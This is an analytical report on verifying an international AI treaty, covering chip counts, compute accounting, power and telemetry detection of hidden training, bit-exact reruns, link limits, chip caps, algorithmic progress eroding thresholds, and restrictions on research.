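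The American count should be more accurate in percentage terms, because five US companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, and they report their spending to investors. But the American stock is much larger. If it contained 14.5 million H100-equivalents, about 72% of the world total in Koopmanschap and Barten's figures, a 1% error would be 145,000 of them.

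A treaty could improve on this, because China never agreed to the US export controls, and selling the restricted chips inside China is legal. Under a treaty, China could let owners declare smuggled chips without punishment. But a government determined to cheat could hide chips more effectively than private smugglers can. If inspections and supplier records reduced the error to 5%, the count for a country with two million H100-equivalents would still be off by 100,000. Five percent is roughly the share of the world's chips that Koopmanschap and Barten leave unaccounted for.

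### How much error each limit tolerates

How much an error in the count matters depends on what the agreement limits. The table shows how far different numbers of hidden chips would take a country above a national cap of two million H100-equivalents, about China's estimated stock at the end of 2025. It also shows how long a training run would take on those chips, under the same optimistic assumptions as the earlier calculation for 16 H100s.

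| Hidden H100-equivalents | Excess over the cap | Time to reach 10^24 FLOP | Time to reach 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.005% | 4 months | 32 years |
| 1,000 | 0.05% | 12 days | 3 years |
| 10,000 | 0.5% | 28 hours | 4 months |
| 100,000 | 5% | 3 hours | 12 days |

If the cap is meant to stop either country from gaining a large advantage in computing power, even 100,000 hidden chips hardly matter. Inspectors could miss a whole data centre and still give both governments a reasonably accurate estimate of how their computing power compares.

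A training threshold allows much less error in the count. The MIRI agreement forbids runs above 10^24 FLOP, and 1,000 hidden chips could pass that in under two weeks, at a site that satellites might well miss. A threshold of 10^27 FLOP, as in *A Narrow Path*, allows more error, because even 10,000 hidden chips would need more than three years to reach it. A lower threshold requires a more exact count, so if algorithmic progress forces the parties to lower theirs, they will also have to find smaller sites.

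A limit on chip use depends on the count because inspectors can't monitor chips they don't know about. Scher and Thiergart's method for checking a training limit begins by locating the chips. Inspectors then exclude sites that are too small to matter and check what the others are computing. One way to do this is "compute accounting", in which an operator shows how many chip-hours (one chip working for one hour) each job used, until too few remain unaccounted for to allow a forbidden training run.

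On the table's assumptions, a run of 10^24 FLOP takes about 280,000 chip-hours. A country with two million declared H100-equivalents has 48 million chip-hours available every day. Even if its operators accounted for all of them, a secret site with 10,000 chips would add 240,000 unrecorded chip-hours a day and could finish the forbidden run on its second day. A government therefore could not avoid intrusive chip counts by choosing a use limit, and it would also have to accept inspections of what its declared chips were doing.

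## How well can the use of chips be verified?

After inspectors find a country's chips, they still have to learn what the chips compute. An operator, such as a cloud company or an army, must convince inspectors who distrust it that its chips were not used in a forbidden training run. It must do so without revealing its models' parameters, its customers' data or its military work.

Baker and colleagues point out that an operator could use a forbidden system privately, so testing a company's public products wouldn't be enough. They divide the job into searching for undeclared chips and confirming that declared work took place as described, that it followed the rules, and that declared data centres did nothing else. The checks are only as strong as the weakest of these parts, because a cheat will look for the one where inspectors are least likely to notice.

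### Accounting for every chip-hour

The basic method goes back to a 2023 paper by Yonadav Shavit, *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* Shavit proposed that chips log their activity, so that inspectors could later rerun parts of the logged training on computers that both sides trust. Scher and Thiergart make such reruns part of compute accounting, which has four steps:

1. The operator declares every job and how many chip-hours it used.
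2. Inspectors pick jobs at random, rerun parts of them and compare the results with the declaration.
3. Inspectors measure power use and network traffic, and check whether the declared jobs explain the readings.
4. Inspectors compare the unexplained chip-hours with the number that a forbidden run would need.

Take a data centre with 20,000 H100s over 90 days. On the same assumptions as before, a run of 10^24 FLOP needs about 280,000 chip-hours, and a run of 10^26 FLOP needs about 28 million. The operator might declare the following:

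| Use | Chip-hours |
|---|---|
| Total available (20,000 chips × 24 hours × 90 days) | 43.2 million |
| Serving customers | 38 million |
| Small, permitted training runs | 1 million |
| Idle or under repair | 4 million |
| Unexplained | 0.2 million |

The unexplained 200,000 chip-hours are too few for either run, but only if the other lines are true.

Inspectors can test those lines by sampling. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, give the formula:

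chance of finding a false record = 1 − (1 − share of false records)^(number of checks)

By this formula, 3,200 random checks have a 96% chance of finding at least one false record if 0.1% of the records are false. If the operator in the example had recorded a run of 10^24 FLOP as customer service, about 0.64% of its chip-hours would be false. Inspectors would then need about 465 checks for a 95% chance of finding a false record, assuming that every record covers the same number of chip-hours and that a rerun always exposes a false one. A run of 10^26 FLOP would make 64% of the records false, so three checks would be enough.

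Inspectors can confirm the declared jobs by rerunning them, but this can't show that the chips did nothing else. Power readings help because every operation uses energy. However, some operations use much more energy than others, and inspectors can't tell from a meter which kind the chips performed.

Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, calculated how much hidden computation a power record would not rule out. They used measurements from the A100, an older NVIDIA chip, and assumed that the declared work really ran. The table applies their percentages to the example as a rough illustration for H100s.

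| Evidence | Hidden computation, as a share of capacity | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Power readings alone, worst case | 116% | 50 million chip-hours |
| Power readings alone, against a schedule designed to deceive | At least 41% | 18 million chip-hours |
| Power readings with the strictest extra checks and restrictions | 5.9% | 2.5 million chip-hours |

The first figure exceeds 100% because chips can do some kinds of work faster than the declared kind. The figure is a cautious upper bound, so a real operator could probably hide less. Kimpson and colleagues still conclude that power readings alone constrain computation only weakly.

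Even in the best case, 2.5 million chip-hours could stay hidden. That is about a tenth of what a run of 10^26 FLOP needs but nine times what a run of 10^24 FLOP needs. Power accounting in this data centre could therefore help to enforce a ban at 10^26 FLOP but not the MIRI agreement's ban at 10^24.

The problem also grows with the number of chips, because the measurement error is a percentage of capacity while the training threshold is a fixed amount. For a country with two million H100-equivalents, 5.9% of 90 days' capacity is about 255 million chip-hours, enough for nine training runs of 10^26 FLOP. Using it all would be difficult, because an operator would have to combine hidden work from many sites. Still, a smaller national stock would make a use limit easier to verify.

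### Getting the same answer twice

When inspectors rerun a computation to check it, the result can differ from the original because chips round numbers as they calculate. Small differences in rounding can lead a language model to choose different words. Inspectors then have to decide whether a mismatch is harmless or a sign of cheating.

*DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) reduces this uncertainty by making the original and the rerun use the same random choices. The method then compares each token, a word or piece of a word, with what a trusted copy of the model would have produced. One test measured how well it could detect whether an operator had replaced a model with a compressed version that stored each number in 4 bits. After 300 tokens, the method scored above 0.999 on a scale where 1 means perfect separation of honest and altered output and 0.5 means guessing.

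In *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, Cankaya (2026) reproduced inference bit for bit, without slowing the original service or needing the same type of NVIDIA chip for the rerun. The operator has to record enough detail about how it ran the job. If inspectors require an exact match, they no longer have to accept small discrepancies that a cheater could exploit.

Both studies concern inference. To check training, inspectors would rerun a random segment and see whether the result roughly matched the one the operator declared. Baker and colleagues warn that an operator might be able to fabricate plausible results without doing the declared work, so inspectors would need further tests to catch this.

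### Telling training from inference

To enforce a training threshold, inspectors mainly need to tell training from inference, and the two differ physically. During inference, data pass forward through a model to produce an answer. Training adds a backward pass, which calculates how each parameter should change, and then a step that updates the parameters. The backward pass takes about twice as much computation as the forward pass. In a large training run, thousands of chips repeat this cycle together, about once a second. Their power use rises while they calculate and falls while they exchange results.

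Researchers tested several ways of recognising these patterns in 2026. Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, used readings that NVIDIA chips already report, such as temperature, power and memory use. They collected data from 1,404 runs on nine GPU models. Their method would work against a government only if the government couldn't falsify the readings, and preventing that would require new security features.

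An external sensor avoids that problem. *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (Gargiulo and Kulp, 2026) used a probe clamped around the power cables of a single H200 to record its current for five seconds at a time. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) used the same kind of probe but recorded only permitted work, then flagged anything that differed from those recordings. Inspectors using this second method wouldn't have to predict how someone might disguise forbidden training, but they would need complete and honest recordings of the permitted work. A corrupted recording could make the method fail without warning.

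Putting a probe on every chip would take a lot of work, so *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) uses simulated power data to study a single meter for a whole data centre.

| Study | Ordinary training | Disguised training | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman and Tajdari | 98.2% accuracy overall | 43–87% detected in the hardest cases | 3.06% of other work |
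| Gargiulo and Kulp | 97% accuracy in separating training, inference and non-AI work | At least 99% detected for three disguises; 48–88% for a fourth, or at least 98% with an extra rule | Included in the accuracy figure |
| Kimpson | At least 99.9% of recordings detected | All 188 hidden episodes detected | One in 8.8 hours |
| Kimpson and colleagues (simulation) | At least 96% detected | At least 87% detected over a day, against the strongest disguise | 1% for ordinary training; 0.1% per run in the day-long test |

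These are good results for such cheap instruments, but they come from small experiments. The two probe studies each used one chip, and Kimpson ran a model with only 168 million parameters. None of these studies tested a real data centre with thousands of chips, or an operator with a government's resources.

False alarms would also be a problem at scale. If a country had two million chips doing only permitted work, a 3.06% error rate would flag about 61,000 of them in a single check. At Kimpson's rate of one alarm every 8.8 hours, 20,000 separately monitored chips would produce about 55,000 alarms a day, though that rate is based on a single alarm and the true rate could be very different. Inspectors could ignore most isolated alarms, since a large training run would keep thousands of chips busy for days or weeks. These methods are therefore better suited to choosing which chips to investigate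 than to proving a violation.

Disguising a training run also slows it, by 28% to 69% in Gargiulo and Kulp's tests. The strongest disguise in the data-centre simulation would require 93% to 267% more computation to train an equally good model, judging by small-scale training tests. An operator using it would have to hide about two to four times as many chip-hours, which would make compute accounting more likely to expose the run.

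In 2025 the UN Scientific Advisory Board said states could verify, now or soon, how computing power is split between training and inference. The 2026 tests support this for operators who cooperate but leave more doubt about operators who try to deceive inspectors.

### Limiting the links between chips

Inspectors could also make large training runs impractical on chips meant for inference. Chips that train a model together have to exchange gradients, the corrections to the model's parameters. For a model with 100 billion parameters, at two bytes per correction, one full set of gradients is 200 gigabytes. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that each token sent to a customer carries about 200 bytes of packaging, so an answer of 1,000 tokens is roughly 200 kilobytes, a millionth of the size of the gradients.

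Scher and Thiergart suggest dividing chips into groups of, for example, 128, with fast links within each group and slow links out of it. A group could then run a large model and send its answers to customers, but it couldn't efficiently join other groups in a training run. They consider this especially promising because it would probably need only minor changes to existing technology. Inspectors would need physical access to the chips but wouldn't have to see any code.

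The protection that link limits give depends on the compute threshold. A group of 128 H100s working alone would need about 25 years to reach 10^26 FLOP but only about 90 days to reach 10^24. Limiting links between groups of this size would therefore work well with a high threshold, but the MIRI agreement's lower threshold would require smaller groups or other checks within each group. Training methods that need less communication would weaken the limits.

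### Why reinforcement learning blurs the line

Reinforcement learning is a form of post-training in which a model learns from its own attempts. The model might try a programming problem many times, and a grader, often another program, scores each attempt. The developer then adjusts the model's parameters to make successful attempts more likely.

Generating the attempts is inference, even though their purpose is to train the model. A chip writing practice solutions could draw power in much the same way as one writing code for a customer. If 90% of a run's computation went into the attempts, a power sensor that detected every parameter update would still miss that 90%. Link limits are also less effective, because the attempts are mostly text and need little bandwidth.

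The treaty would have to state whether computation spent on practice attempts counts towards the training threshold. Scher and colleagues define a training run broadly, which suggests that it should count, but inspectors would still need to identify it. Rerunning the computation could help, because the operator would have to produce the actual inputs and outputs. Network records could also help, since answers to customers leave the data centre, whereas practice attempts can stay inside. Scher and Thiergart expected that future agreements might have to focus on post-training or inference, not just pre-training.

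### Checking work without seeing it

Several proposals would let inspectors check secret models and data without seeing them.

The system designed by Cankaya and colleagues puts a device on every cable that carries information into or out of a data centre. The device computes a hash for each piece of data. A hash is a short digital fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the data. Inspectors receive only the hashes, and the operator keeps the data. Later, inspectors choose some hashes at random, and the operator must submit the matching data to a secure facility for checking. The operator can't substitute other data, because its hash wouldn't match.

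*There is no need for mutually trusted chips* explains that computers inside that facility would rerun the work and report an answer in a format agreed beforehand, which might be just "pass" or "fail". Scher and Thiergart called a data centre that both sides trust "a tall order". Cankaya's *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* (2026) proposes that each side instead supply its own computers for the rerun and compare the results.

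Devices at the edge of a data centre are meant to stop the operator from extracting the results of a forbidden run, though they don't directly stop the run itself. *Verifying AI Compute by Bounding Unexplained Information Exfiltration* proposes a way to measure how well this works. Inspectors would check how accurately they can predict the data leaving the building from the permitted work. The more accurate the prediction, the less information about undeclared work the data could contain.

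Cryptography might eventually replace some of this equipment. An operator would run an agreed test on its private data and prove that the result was correct without revealing the data, as Lawfare explains. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips* proposes relying on repeated computation for now and switching to such proofs if they become practical.

The inspectors' equipment also raises suspicions, because a power meter or network device could contain a hidden transmitter. Baker and colleagues suggest that both countries approve a simple, shared design, scan the finished devices and take some of them apart. At a secure facility, inspectors would supply and guard the computers, while the operator's side would control the surrounding room and check everything that left it. The operator's side might also need to enclose the facility in a metal cage that blocks radio signals.

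### How long it would take to build

Baker and colleagues group the available methods into six layers. If fully developed, each layer could verify compliance largely on its own, so the others would still work if one failed.

| Layer | What it would do | Readiness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Chips record and sign what they compute | Severe security problems; existing chips may need replacing |
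| Network taps | Devices sample the data exchanged between chips | Could be added to existing chips, but technical and security problems remain |
| Physical sensors, with reruns | Inspectors check declared work and measure power and other signals | Could be added to existing chips, but technical problems remain |
| Whistleblower programmes | Staff report violations confidentially | Ready to use; effectiveness unclear |
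| Interviews | Inspectors question staff and look for inconsistencies | Relatively simple; effectiveness unclear |
| National intelligence | Each government gathers its own evidence | In use already; harder for others to verify |

Inspectors could learn the most from security features in chips, but these features have a poor record. Baker and colleagues cite an Intel report that in 2024 researchers found 55 vulnerabilities in security technologies made by Intel and its competitor AMD. Companies usually can't repair a hardware flaw after making the chip, and replacing four million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

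Estimates of when the technical methods could be ready vary:

- Scher and Thiergart expected most methods to need years of research. They thought that engineers could design and test one kind of secure monitoring processor in less than two years and then add it to existing chips.
- Harack and colleagues (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, thought that states could verify rules on data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort. This would require purpose-built hardware and a data centre that both sides had verified.
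- Scher and colleagues cite an estimate of two to five years for chip features that could withstand a capable state that feared getting caught. Less secure versions might take only months.
- Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, examine methods that could be in place in about a year, including checks on what exported chips are used for. They were writing about US export controls, but think that the methods could also help to monitor international agreements.

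These estimates assume that someone funds the work. Scher and colleagues wrote in late 2025 that they knew of no significant progress on the chip features since the January 2024 estimate they cite. The 2026 experiments have advanced external sensors and reruns, though mostly in laboratories and simulations.

Scher and Thiergart emphasise that physical inspections can often replace verification technology that isn't ready, so governments willing to admit inspectors could start verifying chip use sooner.

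Chinese and Western researchers have begun to work on verification together. In *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, published in November, Shih, Song and colleagues (2026) discuss how to turn broad goals for AI into specific claims that the two countries could check. They distinguish oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based verification, which they treat as complementary. Judging by the names, the first would include on-site inspection, the second cryptographic proofs and the third monitoring equipment in data centres. They find that some mechanisms are more mature than others, and they call for more research, testing and discussions with governments and industry.

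### What happens to chips that inspectors can't check

For the continuous checks that Article VII of the MIRI agreement requires, the technical body chooses the methods, which may include:

- inspectors on site;
- tamper-proof cameras;
- measurements of power, heat and network traffic;
- security features on the chips, including a way to disable them remotely;
- operators' declarations of what their chips are doing;
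- reruns of declared work.

The technical body may also limit the links between chips, their speed or the precision of their calculations to make permitted and forbidden work easier to tell apart. Military and intelligence sites could have more automated monitoring and fewer visits by foreign inspectors. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that other countries might find this unfair.

Constant monitoring on this scale has precedents. The International Atomic Energy Agency uses more than 1,400 cameras, 400 radiation and other sensors, and 23,000 seals at nuclear facilities around the world. The US nuclear regulator keeps two resident inspectors at each commercial power plant.

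If these methods don't give the technical body enough assurance, the operator has to switch the chips off. Inspectors or approved instruments then check that the chips stay off, which is much simpler than checking what a running chip computes. Operators therefore have a strong reason to help inspectors, because they lose the use of their chips if they block monitoring.

Article VII could also be expensive for honest operators. It doesn't say how much assurance is enough, so the United States and China could disagree about whether a method works while large commercial data centres stand idle. Baker and colleagues suggest a more gradual response to ambiguous evidence. Inspectors would first ask for an explanation, then investigate further or demand more intrusive checks, and only later call for a temporary shutdown.

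A strict technical body would probably have to keep many chips off at first. Judging by the 2026 results, it couldn't use power readings alone to rule out a run of 10^24 FLOP in a data centre with 20,000 H100s. The data centre could keep running only if on-site inspectors, reruns and link limits provided the missing assurance. Until they did, the switch-off rule would work much like a cap on the number of chips in operation, set by how many the inspectors could check.

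## Can a cap on chips alone bound frontier training?

Negotiators might prefer to limit only the number of chips because checking what chips compute is so difficult. A cap on computing power limits the largest training run a country can carry out. But a cap that leaves enough chips for a national economy still allows runs far larger than today's largest, and better algorithms keep increasing what a country can achieve within that limit.

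### What a million chips can do

Suppose a treaty allows each country one million H100-equivalents, about half of China's estimated stock at the end of 2025. On the same assumptions as before, each chip completes about 10^15 useful operations per second, so the whole stock completes about 10^21 per second. At that rate, it would take about 17 minutes to pass 10^24 FLOP, the threshold where the MIRI agreement's ban begins.

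A large run wouldn't have to interrupt normal services either. One per cent of the chips, running for 100 days, would complete about 8.6 × 10^25 FLOP, close to the 2025 frontier of about 10^26 FLOP, and the other 990,000 chips could keep serving customers.

The same calculation can be done in reverse. The table shows how small a country's chip stock would have to be for the cap alone to rule out a training run of a given size, even if the country used every chip on that run for a year.

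| Training run to rule out | Largest permissible stock (H100-equivalents) |
|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP (MIRI agreement's ban) | 32 |
| 10^26 FLOP (roughly the 2025 frontier) | 3,200 |
| 10^27 FLOP (ban in *A Narrow Path*) | 32,000 |
| 10^28 FLOP | 320,000 |

A cap of 3,200 chips would prevent a repeat of the largest training runs of 2025. But no government with a large AI industry is likely to accept it, because it would leave the whole country with less than a sixth of the chips in one 20,000-H100 supercomputer.

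A looser cap still has some value. With a million chips, a country could complete at most about 3 × 10^28 FLOP in a year, roughly 300 times the compute of a 10^26 FLOP run. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, cite an estimate that training runs have grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010. After about three years at that pace, a developer that started at 10^26 FLOP would need the entire national stock for 100 days to complete one run. The cap would therefore eventually slow the growth of training runs, probably before then, since few governments would switch off every other AI service for a single run.

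### Why the national total matters

Capping the size of the largest data centre would tighten the limit only while a training run has to stay in one place. If a country with a million chips spread a run over ten sites and lost half its speed to slow connections, it would still pass 10^24 FLOP in about 33 minutes.

Small sites could also work together. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026), a MIRI paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, names distributed training as one of the main ways to train a dangerous model on small, unmonitored clusters. A thousand clusters of 16 H100-equivalents, each just small enough to escape monitoring, would reach 10^24 FLOP in about 17 hours if they worked together perfectly, or in about a week if slow connections wasted nine-tenths of their capacity. Under the MIRI agreement, chips that work on the same job count as one cluster, so the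 combination would be illegal, but inspectors would have to discover that the clusters were cooperating.

Barnett suggests several responses. States could limit the memory of unmonitored clusters, since large models need a lot of it, or lower the permitted cluster size, which would bring more owners under monitoring. They could also ask internet providers to look for suspicious patterns of data transfer, though a competent adversary might disguise these. Another option is to leave the search to intelligence agencies.

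A developer could also get around a national cap by combining chips at home with chips it rents abroad, so the ceiling on its training run is the total stock of every country whose chips it can use.

### Better chips and better algorithms

Three trends raise the computing power available for AI, and a cap on chips affects them differently. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) estimates that computing power per dollar grows about 1.5-fold a year, spending on hardware about 2.5-fold, and the efficiency of algorithms at least threefold. Together, these rates imply growth of about 11-fold a year in "effective compute", a measure that counts a doubling of efficiency the same as a doubling of chips.

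A cap in H100-equivalents stops the first two trends. If chips become twice as fast, a country may keep only half as many, so it benefits through lower prices and electricity bills. A cap on the number of chips would not adjust for faster chips. Neither kind of cap stops algorithms from improving.

Over five years, effective compute would grow about 180,000-fold without a cap and 243-fold under a cap on computing power. The cap would greatly slow growth, but a country could still do far more than when it signed the agreement.

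A cap in H100-equivalents would also fail to account for some hardware improvements. Faster memory and better links between chips can raise utilisation without changing a chip's official rating, though a country that already achieves 50% utilisation could gain at most a factor of two. Scher and colleagues also use the same rating as the AI Diffusion Rule, speed times bits per number, so a chip that does 4-bit arithmetic twice as fast as 8-bit arithmetic scores the same for both. If developers learned to train well with 4-bit numbers, a capped stock could complete twice as many operations. The MIRI agreement's training threshold would still account for this, because it would count all the operations.

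### How fast algorithms improve

The threefold rate comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), in which Anson Ho and colleagues found that the computation needed to pre-train a model to a given level of performance fell to about a third each year between 2012 and 2023. Their data end before developers began training models to reason at length before answering.

Newer estimates are mostly higher. In February 2026, Ho gave a personal best guess of tenfold a year in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, after accounting for post-training and better data. Ho also lists a 2025 study, written with other colleagues, whose main method gave sixfold. Aaron Scher's main analyses in MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) gave 16-fold and 60-fold, but Scher expected 20-fold for the following year.

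*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) is an important exception. It used experiments on individual innovations to reconstruct the historical algorithmic gains, and could account for about 2.1-fold a year.

| Estimate | What it covers | Gain per year | Stated range | Gain over five years at this rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gundlach and colleagues | Pre-training, 2012–2023 | 2.1× | None for the annual rate | 41× |
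| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | Pre-training, 2012–2023 | 3× | 1.5–64× (95%) | 243× |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | Mostly pre-training | 6× | 2–50× (95%, across model families) | 7,800× |
| Ho, 2026 (Epoch AI) | All training | 10× | 2–50× (80%) | 100,000× |
| Scher, 2025 (MIRI) | Catching up with existing models | 20× | 2–200× (80%) | 3.2 million× |

The ranges are wide because public data are poor. Developers seldom publish how much computation they used, and benchmarks go out of date quickly. Scher grouped models by their score on a set of benchmarks and measured how quickly the minimum computation used to train a model at each level fell. The results ranged from about a twofold reduction a year at one level to about 30,000-fold at another.

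In the discussion under *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, a critic argued that two inefficient models had driven the result. Scher removed them and still got estimates of 16-fold and 44-fold, and the critic withdrew the point. Other objections stand. Developers may tune newer models to do well on benchmarks, and reasoning models move some of the compute from training to inference, where Scher's method doesn't count it.

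Scher also measured something different from Ho's 2024 paper, the rate at which developers catch up with existing models. Catching up is easier than advancing the frontier, partly because developers can train a small model on a larger one's answers, a technique called distillation. Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, which kept 97% of a larger model's abilities with 3% of the training computation. Distillation reduces the computation needed to reproduce existing abilities, but doesn't by itself take developers beyond the best model they can copy. The catch-up rate is therefore a better guide to how soon a small or secret project could match today's models than to how soon anyone could surpass them.

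Some apparent agreement between estimates is also misleading. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists three that all imply that the computation needed halves every six to eight months. But one is a guess by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and another, from *The Price of Progress* (2025), concerns the cost of running models.

Threefold a year is still a reasonable assumption for a treaty, but a cautious treaty would allow for tenfold. Cunningham and colleagues use threefold in their calculations, although they list the higher estimates. They also report that the computation needed to match GPT-2, an early language model, on its basic training measure fell 700-fold between 2019 and 2026, which is about 2.5-fold a year.

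### A cap that shrinks every year

If the computation needed for a given capability falls threefold a year, then after five years a fixed stock of chips can do what would have taken 243 times as many chips at the start. To hold a country's capability constant, a treaty would have to cut the cap by the same factor, from one million H100-equivalents to about 4,100. If the computation needed fell tenfold a year, the cap would have to drop to ten. That last figure is not a forecast, but it shows how quickly a fixed numerical cap could stop limiting capability.

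Even halting chip production wouldn't shrink the stock quickly enough. Suppose chips last four years and a country's stock is evenly spread across ages.

| Years after production stops | Share of chips still working | Share that a threefold annual cut allows |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 33% |
| 2 | 50% | 11% |
| 3 | 25% | 4% |
| 4 | 0% | 1% |

For the first three years, the country would have to destroy or surrender working chips to stay under its cap. Production has grown so fast that real stocks contain mostly new chips, so they would shrink more slowly than the stock in the table.

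The economic loss would be smaller than these numbers suggest, because running models also gets more efficient. *The Price of Progress* estimates that algorithms reduce that cost about threefold a year as well. At that rate, a country could provide the same amount of today's AI services each year with a third as many chips as the year before. But it would have no room for growth in demand, and every owner would have to give up working equipment.

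### Would a cap slow the algorithms too?

Supporters of a chip cap could reply that algorithmic progress would slow under one. Researchers test their ideas on chips, so fewer chips should mean fewer discoveries. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used only about 10% of its research and development computing for final training runs in 2024, with the rest going to experiments and other runs that didn't produce a released model.

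The best evidence for this reply comes from Gundlach and colleagues. They removed or replaced one innovation at a time in small language models and measured how much more computation each model then needed. At small scale, all the innovations they tested added up to an efficiency gain of less than tenfold, far below the 22,000-fold gain that Ho and colleagues had estimated for 2012 to 2023.

Most of the missing gain seems to depend on scale. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* gives the hypothetical example of an algorithm that doubles efficiency at 10^15 FLOP but multiplies it by 1,000 at 10^25. Gundlach and colleagues found a real example in the move from LSTMs, an older kind of neural network, to transformers, which today's language models use. The transformer's advantage was about 8-fold at one level of performance and 29-fold at a higher one, and they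 calculate that it kept growing with more computation.

They attribute 88% of the efficiency gains they could reconstruct, measured on a logarithmic scale, to the transformer and a better balance between model size and the amount of training data. For a developer using only 10^16 FLOP, they estimate that algorithms improved perhaps 20-fold in a decade, less than the 32-fold improvement expected from hardware. They conclude that regulatory limits on computing power might substantially slow algorithmic progress.

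Gundlach and colleagues' models had at most 29 million parameters, so they had to extrapolate their results across about five orders of magnitude of computation. They didn't test better data or recent reasoning methods. Epoch AI suspects that much of the progress came from data, and notes that models improved in the year before February 2026 without much growth in training computation. A chip cap would do little to stop such improvements, except where developers need chips to generate the data.

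Research from the University of Chicago also suggests that major advances need a lot of computing power. The team reviewed past innovations and ran some small tests, described in Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*, and found that the biggest innovations had taken large amounts of computing power to develop and validate. This is compatible with Barnett's 2025 finding that researchers had developed around half of the innovations behind Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 on very little hardware, because those innovations may be the less important ones.

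Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure whether researchers can make up for a lack of chips. They studied how four AI companies changed their mix of staff and computing power as relative prices changed between 2014 and 2024. From this they estimated the elasticity of substitution, which is above 1 if staff can readily replace chips and close to 0 if neither is much use without the other.

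| What researchers need | Estimated elasticity | What it would mean under a chip cap |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power of any kind | 2.58 | More or better researchers could keep progress going |
| Experiments close to the size of frontier models | −0.10, statistically indistinguishable from 0 | Extra researchers would achieve almost nothing |

The two models give opposite answers, and the data can't show which is right. Whitfill and Wu had only 27 observations, and they assumed that every company always used a third as much computing power for research as for training. The OpenAI estimate in Cunningham and colleagues suggests about nine times as much, though the two sources may classify runs differently. Whitfill and Wu warn that an error in this assumption could badly distort their second result in particular.

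Even if progress does depend on large experiments, it would take several years for a cap of one million chips to prevent them. A limit on the size of individual runs would affect them sooner, because researchers couldn't test how an idea performed above the limit, but they could still run many smaller tests. A million chips could complete about 31,500 runs of 10^24 FLOP in a year, one after another. This is an argument for combining a training threshold, which restricts the size of experiments, with a stock cap, which restricts their number.

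### Training thresholds erode as well

Algorithmic progress weakens a training threshold just as it weakens a chip cap. If the computation needed for a dangerous capability falls threefold a year, a threshold meant to prevent that capability has to fall threefold a year too. At that rate, the threshold for the MIRI agreement's ban would have to drop from 10^24 to 10^22 FLOP, where monitoring now begins, in a little over four years, or in two years if the computation needed fell tenfold a year.

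The drafters can avoid lowering the threshold immediately by starting with a safety margin. If they set the threshold 100 times below the danger point, the margin would last four years, but nobody knows where the danger point is.

DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, a Chinese model from September 2025, took about 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP to train, which the MIRI agreement would forbid. In the discussion of Scher's post, a critic predicted that a year later a developer would need only about 3 × 10^23 FLOP to match the model's benchmark score, and Scher considered that quite likely. The agreement would allow a training run of that size with approval.

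The limit on unmonitored clusters also becomes less effective over time. Scher and colleagues calculate that it would have to fall by a factor of three each year to give the same assurance. A limit of 16 H100-equivalents would fall below one H100 in about two and a half years. They warn that ordinary consumer computers would eventually become dangerous, and doubt that governments could monitor them or that it would be right to try.

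Lowering a compute threshold is easier than lowering a chip cap because nobody has to destroy any chips. But more developers then have to ask for permission, and inspectors have to examine more runs, including smaller ones. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* recommends using a threshold as a filter to select models for further scrutiny, with a procedure for updating it. Regulators can then judge the selected models by what they can do. Without regular updates, they would miss dangerous models that fell below the threshold.

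If Gundlach and colleagues are right that most past progress came from a few large changes, a fixed threshold might weaken slowly for years and then very suddenly. Scher and colleagues also worry about this, citing an estimate that the transformer alone cut the computation needed 7.2-fold, about two years of normal progress. Parties that reviewed a threshold once a year could respond too late.

### Banning research to protect the limits

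To prevent this erosion, the MIRI agreement restricts training and also research that would make the limits ineffective. Barnett, one of its drafters, thinks governments would probably need some restriction on such research to restrain AI progress for more than a few months.

Article VIII covers research into:

- training methods that would make general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to develop;
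- distributed training that would let developers avoid monitored data centres;
- better ways of manufacturing AI chips;
- faster or more efficient chip designs.

The technical body would classify this research as either banned or controlled, meaning that governments monitor it. States could not fund, teach or publish banned research. Work on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis or climate models, would remain legal if it didn't advance general abilities. Monitored training runs could use only approved methods, so an unfamiliar method in the code would suggest that someone had done banned research.

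The bans on chip research matter more in an agreement without a stock cap. Under a cap measured in H100-equivalents, a country with faster chips would have to keep fewer of them. It could still benefit from more efficient chips if it hid them, since they need smaller buildings and less cooling.

Scher and colleagues admit that restricting research is controversial and normally a bad idea. It would also be difficult in practice because general and specific research overlap. A team might find a more efficient way to train models that read X-rays, and another developer could then use it to train a language model. The technical body would have to judge such cases before anyone knew how widely a method applied. It could ban too little, making the thresholds gradually less effective, or ban too much and hold back useful science.

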